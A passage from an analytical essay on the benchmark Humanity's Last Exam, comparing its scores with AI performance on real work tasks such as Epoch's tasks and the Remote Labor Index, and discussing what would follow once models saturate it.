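The model with the best exam scores also did the best work, which is some evidence that the exam measures more than the ability to answer its own questions. Among the other models, exam scores tracked work less closely. Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by more than eight points on the original exam but tied with it on the work tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored eight points higher than its predecessor on HLE-Diamond but apparently did no better on the work tasks, though Epoch may have changed some of those tasks between the rounds. Four models are too few to show how well exam scores predict work in general.

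The finding that no model met the standard also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop the tasks that AI can already do, AI will fail the ones that are left. The result fairly describes what still needs a person at Epoch, but it understates how much of the work AI already does.

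A larger test supports the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in all, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety developed it with Scale Labs, and the same organisations are behind Humanity's Last Exam. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

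Fable 5 had scored about 55% on the exam's text-only questions without tools. The two tests use different scales, so the difference between their percentages isn't meaningful. But a client who read the exam score as the share of expert jobs the model could do would have overestimated that share by a factor of more than three.

Hong and colleagues list reasons why test scores outpace economic effects, and each applies to Humanity's Last Exam. Test makers often choose questions to challenge existing AI, without reference to a human standard, and the makers of this exam screened theirs against the models of 2024. Test makers also prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train for the test.

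### The case for an imperfect yardstick

Being easy to mark is also the exam's great advantage. Epoch's staff had to judge essays and graphics by hand, and the freelance index requires human evaluators for every project. A tester running Humanity's Last Exam needs only the public questions, the marking instructions and access to a small judge model. Because the exam is so easy to run, it has a record that no test of realistic work matches. Dozens of models, from several companies and two continents, have scores on it, and anyone can trace a rise from 3% to 74%.

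The makers wanted the exam to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing AI's progress, its risks and possible rules. That seems reasonable, provided that reports of a score state what it measures and whether the model used tools. Most of the confusion in the press came from reports that mixed scores with and without tools, or that turned a result on "closed-ended academic questions" into a claim about "every human expert".

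For policy, the exam was always an indirect measure. Its makers banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction, so a high score doesn't directly measure the knowledge that governments might most want to keep out of the wrong hands. Governments could still take a rising score as a warning that models were getting better at expert subjects in general, and faster than many people assumed.

The exam's makers did not expect it to last. They write in the Nature paper that they intend it to speed up the move to tests of more dynamic and open-ended abilities. On that view, a near-perfect score would mean the exam had served its purpose.

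### What would change once models max out the exam

The most immediate effect would be on rankings. Scale Labs ranks one model above another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so a model would need nearly 97% to rank above one at 95%. If the answer key were accurate, there would still be room for one or two distinct ranks at the top.

With the actual answer key, the ranking would become unreliable earlier, at the noise ceiling, because a model can score above it only by reproducing the key's mistakes. A developer who removed the exam's answers from its training data could then rank below one who had not. From that point on, customers choosing between the best models would do better to ignore the exam.

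Humanity's Last Exam would still have some use for testing small and cheap models, which will probably score well below the ceiling for a while after the largest models reach it. A developer could use it to compare these models, or to check whether a cheaper version of a model had lost much knowledge.

Humanity's Last Exam would no longer be useful as a warning of advances in AI. A policymaker who watched only this score would have seen it rise about ninefold between January 2025 and November 2026, counting results achieved with tools. After saturation, a far more capable model could raise the score by only a point. Large gains would still show up on tests where AI does badly, such as the freelance projects, where the best rate is about 16%, and the search for new machine-learning techniques, where it is 15%.
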